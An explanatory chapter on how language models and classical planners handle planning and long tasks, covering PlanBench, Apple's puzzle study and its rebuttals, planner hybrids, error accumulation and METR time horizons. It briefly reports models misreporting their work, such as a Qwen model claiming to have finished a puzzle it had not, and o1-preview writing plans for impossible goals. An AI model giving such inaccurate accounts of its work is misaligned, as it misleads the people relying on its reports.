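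Both columns describe the same problem, so a solver that works only from preconditions and effects will solve either version. A solver that relies on knowing how blocks behave, or on having read many Blocksworld solutions, can use much less of that knowledge on the renamed version. Researchers call such a version obfuscated.

### How a planner searches

Three first moves are possible: C to the table, C onto B, or B onto C. The simplest kind of planner lists the states these moves lead to, then the states one move later, and so on until it reaches the goal. That works for three blocks, which have only 13 possible arrangements, but ten blocks have almost 59 million.

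Practical planners therefore estimate how far each state is from the goal and explore the most promising states first. LAMA, a widely used planner, computes one of its estimates as if actions never made a fact false. By this estimate, moving C to the table leaves two more actions, while each of the other first moves leaves three, so the planner would try the right move first, even though that move achieves neither part of the goal.

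A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it always finds a plan when one exists. Language models are neither, so anyone who uses one as a planner has to check its plans.

Even a good planner can run out of time, because a problem with *n* yes-or-no facts can have up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> states, more than a billion for 30 facts. In 1994 Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows moderately with the problem's size. No known method solves all such problems quickly. Some kinds of problem are still easy. In Blocksworld, a planner can always reach the goal by putting every block on the table and then building the stacks from the bottom up, which takes at most two moves per block.

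### PlanBench

PlanBench, a benchmark that Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues presented in 2023, made planning a standard test of language models. GPT-4 solved about a third of its Blocksworld problems, most of which had three to five blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is a version that disguises the terms, so that picking up a block becomes "attack" and one block resting on another becomes "craves". GPT-4 solved at most 4% of these problems.

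GPT-4's fall from a third to almost nothing suggests that it relied on familiar wording for most of its plans. People would probably find the mystery version harder too, as they do with the abstract form of Wason's card task, but five blocks have only 501 arrangements. Follow-up studies by Kaya Stechly and colleagues, summarized in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026), showed that language models struggled to correct their own plans and that a chain of thought helped only a little. In 2024 Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that language models can't plan by themselves but can help other programs to plan.

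OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, appeared later that year and solved 98% of the Blocksworld problems and 53% of the mystery ones. It solved only about 24% of larger problems that had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 actions. When Valmeekam's team gave o1-preview impossible goals, it still wrote a full plan in about half the cases. An ordinary planning program solved every solvable problem in a fraction of a second.

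### Competition problems

In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used far larger problems. They took eight domains (kinds of planning problem) from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them. The largest tasks had 477 blocks to stack or 470 passengers to carry by lift. Each model had one attempt at every task, without tools, and a program called VAL checked the plans. For comparison, LAMA had 30 minutes per task on a single processor core. The team then replaced every name with a random string and repeated the test.

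A 2026 revision of the study, retitled *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, added newer models and stronger planners. Renaming doesn't affect a planner, so its results are the same in both columns:

| Tasks solved, out of 360 | Original names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
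| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 245 | 231 |
| Best planner (2026) | 234 | 234 |

GPT-5 and LAMA almost tied overall, but their results differed widely between domains. GPT-5 solved a total of 50 more tasks than LAMA in two of the domains, and LAMA solved a total of 49 more in the other six. GPT-5's biggest lead was in Spanner, where a worker walks towards a gate, picks up spanners on the way and uses them to tighten nuts. The worker can't turn back, and each spanner works only once. LAMA's estimate ignores both limits because it assumes that nothing ever becomes false, so it doesn't reflect the loss when the worker walks past a spanner. LAMA solved 15 of the 45 Spanner tasks. A person would see that the worker should pick up every spanner, and GPT-5 solved all 45 tasks. It still solved 38 when the names were random, so it wasn't relying only on the meaning of the words.

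With random names, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks, DeepSeek R1 about 40% fewer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6% fewer. The effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro varied by domain. It solved more tasks with random names in four domains, including 28 Blocksworld tasks instead of 21. Some of that variation is probably chance, because the models attempted each task only once. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote considerably more reasoning when the names were random, which suggests that the original names had reduced the reasoning it needed.

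Gemini 3.1 Pro's results are strong evidence against the claim that language models can plan only when the wording is familiar. They are weaker evidence about whether models can plan for new kinds of problems. The tasks were new, but the domains have been public for years, and a model might recognize Blocksworld from the pattern of its preconditions and effects even when every name is random.

The models also used far more computing power. LAMA needed one processor core and 8 gigabytes of memory, while DeepSeek R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes on specialized chips. Corrêa and colleagues do not suggest replacing planners with language models.

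### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues), started a much louder argument about plan length. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules: the Tower of Hanoi, a version of Blocksworld, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces in a row have to change places. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. A simulator checked every move.

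Ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better on the smallest puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, and both scored close to zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model collapsed, the model began to write less reasoning, although it was usually far from its length limit. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it, made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models do not develop problem-solving skills that generalize.

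In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus cited these results as evidence for his view. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, thought the paper got far more attention than it deserved.

### Objections and replies

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment written largely by Claude Opus, raised the most detailed objections. One was that some solutions were too long for the models to write out. A solution for *n* discs takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles its length. At about ten tokens per move, 12 discs take 41,000 tokens and 13 take 82,000. Apple had limited Claude and DeepSeek to 64,000 tokens, which is too few for 13 discs or more.

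Lawsen also pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Apple had used a three-person boat for six or more pairs, but mathematicians had already shown that such a boat can get at most five pairs across. The simulator scored every answer to these puzzles as a failure, including any that correctly said the puzzle was impossible.

In Blocksworld, Apple's prompt told models to use the fewest moves, although the simulator accepted any valid plan. Finding a valid plan is easy, but finding the shortest one is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. A model that followed the instructions would have attempted a much harder problem than the one it was graded on.

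Lawsen had several models write a program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 discs. They nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

Apple's team revised the paper, removing the Tower of Hanoi results for more than 12 discs and the River Crossing results for six or more pairs. They described the River Crossing revision as a change in "puzzle dynamics" and did not say outright that the puzzles were impossible. They also gave evidence that the remaining failures had another cause. Tower of Hanoi with eight discs takes 255 moves, or roughly 2,550 tokens, which is far below the limit, but the models typically made their first illegal move at about move 40. With ten discs, which take 1,023 moves, the first illegal move typically came within the first 100 or so. Models also failed on River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and on a Checker Jumping puzzle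 that takes 24 moves.

This reply is convincing about length limits. Lawsen had suggested that models stopped early by choice, and quoted one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early could explain an unfinished list of moves, but not an illegal move near the beginning.

The two sides were partly arguing about different abilities when they discussed the program. Code for the Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks, so writing it shows only that a model knows the procedure. Shojaee and colleagues compared a model that writes the program to a student who uses software in an exam on integration. But the program is enough for someone who only wants the discs moved.

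### What was left of the collapse

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. The model therefore never had to write a long answer or remember where the discs were. It still began to fail at around eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and had trouble with as few as four. They seldom broke the rules, but often moved discs back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

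On River Crossing, the model did far better than Apple's results suggest. When the team used only puzzles that had solutions, the model got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. This takes nearly 200 crossings, but the method is simple: one pair stays in the boat and ferries the others over one pair at a time. The hardest puzzles had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings are safe. The number of moves was therefore a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the valid plans in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues also had more than 500 actions, about twice as many as the eight-disc solution.

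A narrower claim than Apple's survived the dispute. Reasoning models of early 2025 made mistakes in procedures they had almost certainly learned, often well before they reached their output limits, and giving them the procedure didn't help. A small model can go wrong even sooner. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, answering without extended reasoning, that broke a rule at move 23 of a seven-disc puzzle. It went on listing invalid moves, then reported at move 63 that it had finished, although the solution takes 127 moves. The models in Apple's paper are now well out of date, so the exact points at which they failed are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

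### Training a model to plan

If a model plans badly, its developers can train it on plans. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights on 40,000 problems, each with a valid plan, from ten competition domains. The model then produced valid plans for 82.9% of new problems from the same ten domains, but for none of the problems from two domains it had not trained on.

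The researchers tried three changes. Replacing the names with arbitrary symbols, chosen afresh for each problem, made the model much worse even on familiar domains. So did removing the brackets and time stamps from the training plans, although the actions stayed the same. The third change was reinforcement learning, with VAL scoring the plans. A plan scored 1 if it reached the goal, 0.1 if its actions were legal but did not reach it, and -0.1 if an action was impossible. With reinforcement learning, the model needed about half as much training to learn the familiar domains, but it still produced no valid plans in the two new ones.

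These results come from one small model, trained once with each method to write plans without reasoning first. They show that a model can write valid plans for most problems in ten domains without learning anything that works in an eleventh, but larger models may not have this limit. One of the two unseen domains involved rovers, and GPT-5 solved 14 of the 45 tasks in a similar competition domain without extra training by the testers.

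Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, got much better results from an even smaller model by giving it less to do at each step. A program stores a list of instructions outside the model and shows it only one at a time. For the Tower of Hanoi, the instruction might be to move three discs from peg 1 to peg 3. The model replaces this with three simpler instructions: move two discs to peg 2, move the largest disc to peg 3, and move the two discs from peg 2 to peg 3. It then receives the first of these, and the process repeats until only single moves are left. The model never has to track the positions of all the discs or search through a long record of its own work.

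This model solved every test problem in a simple version of Blocksworld with 5 to 40 blocks. For the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers trained it on puzzles of up to 15 discs but held back some of the instructions. It solved 92% of the puzzles when they held back 5% of the instructions, and 41% when they held back half. Most failures occurred when a disc number or instruction number had not appeared in training, because the model then made an arithmetic mistake and went to the wrong instruction. When ordinary software did that arithmetic, the model solved every puzzle. A version that always took the top instruction from a stack, and so did not need instruction numbers, solved puzzles of up to 20 discs, which take more than a million moves.

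The failures on unseen numbers resemble those of Marcus's network, which could not copy a final 1 after training only on final 0s. The Blocksworld tests could not reveal this problem, because training included every number of blocks from 5 to 40. The researchers also chose the method for each puzzle and broke it into instructions, so by Chollet's developer-aware standard, they did much of the planning. But the model learned to follow a procedure for a million steps, whereas the much larger models in Apple's study failed within a few hundred when they had the procedure in the prompt. This suggests that much of the difficulty is in keeping track of the steps.

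### Short-sighted first moves

In the three-block problem, a solver that always makes the move with the best immediate result would put B on C, since that achieves half the goal. It would then need four more moves, for a total of five instead of three. In other problems the mistake is permanent. In Sokoban, a puzzle about moving boxes in a warehouse, a player who pushes a box into a corner can never get it out.

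In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute the failures of language-model agents on long tasks to choosing whatever looks best at each step. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions that required following a chain of links through a database of facts. One version of the agent took the link that looked best at each step. Another used beam search, which keeps several partial routes and drops those with the lowest scores so far. A third tried out a few further steps before choosing a link.

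As the required chains got longer, the step-by-step agent quickly got worse, and beam search helped only a little. Both usually left the right route within the first few choices and rarely found it again. The agent that looked ahead made its first mistake later and recovered more often. In the most informative test, the researchers chose the agent's first step. All three methods did equally well when that step was right, and all three failed when it was tempting but wrong. The first choice therefore accounted for most of the difference between the methods.

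The team also proved that choosing by immediate scores can be arbitrarily bad. For any such scores, they can construct a problem in which the best-scoring first step leads to no reward and another leads to a large one. Keeping more routes does not solve this, because a problem can contain enough routes with better early scores to displace the right one. In some of these problems, looking one step further is enough to find the best answer.

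The proofs are about agents that choose actions by their immediate scores, and the paper assumes that step-by-step reasoning works this way. This assumption describes the agent in the experiment fairly well, but it fits reasoning models less well because they often consider several possibilities and reject some before they act. Looking ahead also requires knowing what each action will do. The database supplied that information, but an agent in a new environment would have to learn it first, as Astra did when it wrote rules for the ARC games.

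Wang and colleagues' method, FLARE, simulates several possible futures, uses the results to choose one action, and then plans again from the new state. They report that Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE often outperformed the much larger GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning.

### Dividing the work

Planners look ahead and never return an invalid plan, but someone has to describe the problem to them in a formal language, usually PDDL. Language models are good at turning ordinary language into code. In 2023, Bo Liu and colleagues combined the two in LLM+P. A language model translates the problem into PDDL, a planner solves it, and the language model translates the plan back into ordinary language.

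The model's description of the problem often contains mistakes, such as a missing fact or an action that doesn't exist, so later systems repair it in a loop. *Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model drafts the description, a planner searches for a plan, and a validator checks the result. If something fails, a coordinator reads the error messages and picks one of 21 specialized tools, which might correct the syntax, remove invented facts or add missing ones. The planner then tries again.

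Earlier versions used a leading language model as the coordinator and paid for a call to it at every step. Mangannavar and colleagues instead trained a small model as the coordinator, using only repair sequences that had ended in a valid plan. Over 11 domains, it succeeded at least as often as GPT-5-mini and came within three percentage points of Gemini 3 Flash. Coordination cost about 0.4 cents a task, compared with 18 cents for GPT-5-mini.

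The validator in this loop checks the plan against a description that the language model wrote, so it cannot catch errors in that description. Suppose C is on A, but the model writes that all three blocks are on the table. The planner will return a two-move plan, B onto C and then A onto B, and the validator will accept it. On the real table, the first move leaves A under both C and B, so the second move is impossible. Lean likewise cannot detect that a formal theorem differs from the one mathematicians wanted to prove.

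A model can instead propose plans itself and leave only the checking to a verifier. Kambhampati and colleagues tested this arrangement, called LLM-Modulo, by sending GPT-4 the verifier's objections and letting it try again up to 15 times. Success rose to 82% on Blocksworld and 70% on Logistics, a domain about delivering packages, but reached only about 10% on Mystery Blocksworld. A verifier can't help much if the model hardly ever proposes a good plan.

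Unfamiliar vocabulary should matter less when the model only writes a formal description of the problem and a planner solves it. If the description is correct, the planner solves the version about spoons and debts exactly as it solves the one about blocks. The model could still make more mistakes in writing the description, since odd names give it fewer clues that a fact is missing.

Language models can also help a planner search faster. In *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026), models wrote code for planners that break large tasks into smaller ones. The code estimates how far a state is from the goal. A bad estimate slows the search but can't make the planner accept an invalid plan. Planners with these estimates solved at least as many problems as a standard planner in six of seven domains. That comparison favours the language models, because it combines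 the best results from five models and three search methods.

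## Why are long tasks harder, and how long a task can AI systems complete?

A language model has some chance of making a mistake at every step, unlike a planning program, which can make a million moves without an error because an exact rule determines each one. If the laundry machine puts 99% of garments in the right basket, it will sort all 400 of a hotel's garments correctly only 1.8% of the time. This hardly matters in a laundry, because a sock in the wrong basket doesn't affect the next shirt, but later steps in a computer program or a proof depend on earlier ones, so a single mistake can ruin the result.

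### Small errors over many steps

Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happens at the other steps, and nothing can repair a failed step. The chance of completing *n* steps is then *p<sup>n</sup>*. Setting this equal to one half and taking logarithms gives the length at which the odds are even:

*n* = ln(½) / ln(*p*) ≈ 0.69 / (1 − *p*).

A system that gets 99% of its steps right has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that to 693 steps.

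The same arithmetic could account for much of the collapse in Apple's puzzle experiment, where models typically made their first illegal move at about move 40 of the eight-disc Tower of Hanoi. If half of attempts get through 40 moves and the error rate per move stays the same, about 11% will get through the 127 moves for seven discs and 1% through the 255 for eight. Scores could therefore fall to near zero on large puzzles without any loss of ability.

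In lectures from 2023 onwards, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied this calculation to tokens to argue against language models in general. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. He thought only a major redesign could fix this.

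Taken literally, the argument implies that reasoning models should do badly. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the answer irreversibly wrong, a 10,000-token answer would be right about once in 20,000 attempts. Yet reasoning models often write that much, and they solve more problems than models that answer immediately. Most tokens don't commit the model to an answer, and a model can notice its own mistake and correct it a few lines later.

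Agents have more chances to recover from errors because they see the results of their actions. A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and fix the line. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p* and repairs a share *r* of its errors, its rate of unrepaired errors per step is (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). With 99% reliability and nine in ten errors repaired, that rate is 0.1%, and the agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 693 steps, compared with 69 steps without repairs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the best-known measure of task length, attributes recent progress mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

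An agent can't repair errors it doesn't notice, and it can't undo some others, such as deleting a backup before the copy has finished. LeCun's formula is correct for tasks where errors are invisible or permanent, but too pessimistic for tasks where a failed test promptly reveals the error and the agent can try again.

### When a model reads its own mistakes

The formula also assumes that one mistake doesn't make the next more likely. In September 2025, Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave language models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At every turn they named some of the words, and the model had to look up the numbers and add them to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure came from carrying out a known procedure incorrectly.

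Many models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but their accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. The researchers scored each turn separately, so an old error in the total did not count against later additions. Two possible causes of the decline were the growing length of the text and the model's own mistakes in it. To separate them, the researchers wrote artificial histories in which a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at a fixed later turn. Accuracy fell somewhat even with an error-free history, and fell further as the share of wrong answers rose.

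Models may make more errors after seeing earlier ones because they are trained to predict text, and a page with many wrong sums is likely to continue with another. Larger models could keep going for more turns but still showed this effect. Reasoning models did not, and they were also much better at carrying out many steps in a single turn. GPT-5 managed more than 1,000 steps, and Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best, about 430.

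The paper's title refers to how, under the *p<sup>n</sup>* formula, a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. A model that improves from 99% to 99.5% per step gains half a percentage point on a benchmark of short questions, which looks like slow progress. But the length of task it can complete with a 50% chance of success doubles, from 69 steps to 138.

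### A million steps without an error

The Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that cannot correct its errors would have to average no more than one error per 1.5 million moves to have a 50% chance of finishing it. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues completed the puzzle without error using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not do extended reasoning.

The researchers split the task into single moves. A fresh copy of the model handled each move and received only the current position, the previous move and the strategy to follow, so it never read a long history containing earlier mistakes. The program requested the same move repeatedly, counting each answer as a vote, until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It threw away answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these tended to come from a model whose reasoning had gone wrong.

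If each vote is right with probability *p* and votes are independent, the right answer gets *k* votes ahead of a single rival first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

With *p* = 99.8% and *k* = 3, the vote picks a wrong move about once in 124 million moves, so the model has about a 99% chance of making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Without voting, the same model would have about a 50% chance of making just 346 moves in a row without an error.

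The run is strong evidence that accumulating errors need not stop a system built from unreliable parts, but much weaker evidence about ordinary long tasks. Meyerson and colleagues knew the strategy and how to divide the task into steps, and they had chosen a task in which each step has one short correct answer. Someone who asks an agent to find out why a website is slow cannot list the steps in advance. Voting also depends on mistakes being mostly independent, because if a model makes the same mistake every time, the wrong answer wins the vote.

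### Where agents go wrong

Real tasks give an agent more ways to fail than a puzzle does. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) diagnosed agents' failures in tasks involving websites, computer operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Their benchmark, HORIZON, measures a task's length by the fewest actions needed to complete it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200, for example, takes eight actions. By this measure, a short task stays short even if an agent fails at it by clicking a broken button 50 times.

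The team lengthened the operating-system and database tasks by inserting necessary steps, such as permission checks or extra filters. They lengthened the web and robot tasks mostly by joining several into one. GPT-5 mini and Claude 4 Sonnet attempted tasks in all four settings, and the study included more than 3,100 runs. Success rates held up or fell slowly over the first few additions, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early on web tasks, and even small additions lowered success on the simulated robot tasks. Success on operating-system and database tasks held up longer.

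The early drops on joined tasks are roughly what *p<sup>n</sup>* predicts for an agent that handles each part as well as before. An agent that completes 80% of single tasks will complete four unrelated ones in a row 41% of the time. In the other two settings, success plateaued and then dropped. If every step carried the same risk, success would fall fastest at the start and then level off. The plateau followed by a drop suggests that the risk per step rises as the task gets longer, as it did when Sinha's models read their own mistakes. But the inserted steps may also have been harder than the original ones.

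A language model then sorted the failures into seven types. In about 72.5% of failures, the agent misread its surroundings or instructions, planned badly, or built on an earlier mistake. In one database example, an early table omitted the filter for deleted records, so every later calculation carried the same error. The other 27.5% were false assumptions, lost information and what the paper calls catastrophic forgetting, in which the agent ignores an instruction that is still in its input. For example, a shopping agent told to buy only new goods applied the right filter at first, but after a long series of pages it put a refurbished item in the basket.

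These shares are rough. On a trial set of 40 failed runs, the model's labels scored 0.84 for agreement with one human expert's, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Two experts labelling 40 runs scored only 0.61 with each other, so people often disagree about why an agent failed.

Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures dominate long tasks and that stronger models alone are unlikely to remove them. The examples make the first claim plausible, but results from two 2025 models are weak evidence of what stronger ones can do. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) also warn against treating long tasks and memory as the same subject, since a task can need many steps but little text if the harness summarizes as it goes. They found that the harness often limits how long a task an agent can finish, much as it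 limited GPT-5.6 Sol on the ARC games.

### Measuring tasks in human time

The length of a puzzle can be measured in steps, but a programmer's step might be one keystroke or an hour's investigation. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long people take to do them. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) notes that agents seemed to fail more often because they couldn't string many steps together than because they lacked the skills for single steps.

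METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average. For most tasks, the official length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. METR then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of the human time, which can be written as

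chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*T*<sub>50</sub>)<sup>*b*</sup>).

Here *t* is the human time, and *b* sets how steeply success declines. *T*<sub>50</sub> is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which it passes through 80%, which equals *T*<sub>50</sub>/4<sup>1/*b*</sup>.

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent can work alone. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* breaks down the results for GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

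METR also excludes tasks that are long only because they contain many separate pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a 1,000-hour task, since a thousand people could do them at once. Sorting 400 garments would not count either. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system where each repair reveals a new problem and the solver needs to remember what has already failed.

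### From minutes to days

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these values, among others:

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
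|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

The horizon still doubled about every seven months since 2019, but it doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023 and every 89 days for those released since 2024. Doubling every seven months makes the horizon about 3 times as long after a year, and doubling every 89 days makes it about 17 times as long.

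The January update raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214, although the model was the same. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and chance variation between runs, and to a lesser extent to its new testing software. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a METR note from March 2026, calls the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of the choice of statistical model. *How to game the METR plot* adds that only 14 tasks were in the one-to-four-hour range, which mattered most in 2025. Their subjects were public, so a company could have trained on similar tasks, perhaps unintentionally.

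In March, METR also corrected a mistake in its own analysis. The mistake was in regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following noise in the data. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older ones less. The January values for the newest models in the table are therefore probably somewhat too high. A 20% cut is about a third of one doubling, or roughly a month of progress at the recent rate, so it does not change the overall picture.

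After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. In May, METR estimated a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, testers need many tasks that it fails. In January, METR's collection had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them and used estimates for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the collection as nearly saturated.

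METR added longer and more open-ended tasks for its next report, published on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Those figures are second-hand, but they fit the earlier trend. The horizon was 16 hours in March, when METR evaluated Mythos, and doubling every 3.6 months would bring it to 40 hours in about five months.

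People often read more into the trend than it can support. In a note for METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors wrote that many readers overstate the precision of the measurements, although he still believed in the core results. Nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a rougher version of the method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. METR expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

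### Does failure come at a constant rate?

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the *p<sup>n</sup>* argument might explain METR's results. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time that a task requires, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. The chance of success on a task of length *t* is then

2<sup>−*t*/*T*<sub>50</sub></sup>.

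This equals 80% when *t* is 0.32 times *T*<sub>50</sub>, and 99% when *t* is about one seventieth of *T*<sub>50</sub>. If the model were right, a single number would describe an agent's reliability at every task length, and anyone could use it to calculate which tasks were safe to delegate.

METR's estimates for three models, from before the January update, allow a simple check. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists the figures for o3 and GPT-5.

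| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | METR's 80% horizon | Ratio of METR's 80% horizon to the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |

The predicted 80% horizon is too high every time, and for Opus 4.5 it is more than three times too high. This can be read as Opus 4.5 failing more often on short tasks than its 50% horizon would suggest, or succeeding more often on long tasks than its 80% horizon would suggest. With a constant failure rate, its 80% horizon of 27 minutes would imply a 50% horizon of only 84 minutes.

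Differences between tasks are probably a large part of the explanation. Suppose an agent's 50% horizon is 20 hours on half of all tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. Within each half, the agent fails at a constant rate, as Ord supposed. Its 50% horizon across all the tasks is then 118 minutes. Ord's ratio would predict an 80% horizon of 38 minutes, but the true figure is 21 minutes, because the agent fails many short tasks in the harder half. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is therefore 0.18, the same as GPT-5's. GPT-5's split between tasks it always completed and tasks it always failed is direct evidence of such a mixture.

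The failure rate might also fall as a task goes on, for instance if an agent is most likely to fail before it has understood the problem. Ord noticed that the success rate of METR's human testers declined more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict, and suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes. A rising failure rate, such as the one Sinha's team observed, would instead push the ratio above 0.32. METR's results do not rule out a rising failure rate, because a mixture of tasks could hide it.

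Some of the gap may be a statistical artefact. METR computes both horizons from one curve with a single steepness, so a few unexpected failures on short tasks flatten the whole curve and lower the 80% horizon. In a discussion of *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, one commenter argued that estimates of 80% horizons still depend largely on the statistician's prior assumptions. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was also very uncertain at the time, with an interval from under two hours to 21 hours. If the true value were two hours, the predicted 80% horizon would be 39 minutes, much closer to METR's figure.

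The model is therefore a useful first approximation for one kind of task, but a poor way to estimate 80% or 99% horizons from a published 50% horizon. METR does not report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and the results would be sensitive to any broken tasks.

### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and well-specified, and a program can check most of the results. In most jobs, by contrast, an employee knows the project's history, has to find out what colleagues want, and often gets no clear signal that the work is right. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or outside contractor, rather than someone familiar with the project, could do in two hours. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic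 tests.

*AI time horizons double every seven months, METR study shows* (2026) reports that human software maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark. Their objections concerned code quality and project conventions, which the tests did not cover.

The most detailed evidence on real tasks comes from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents completed its researchers' tasks on their own. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. In OpenAI's September figures, which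 covered January to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

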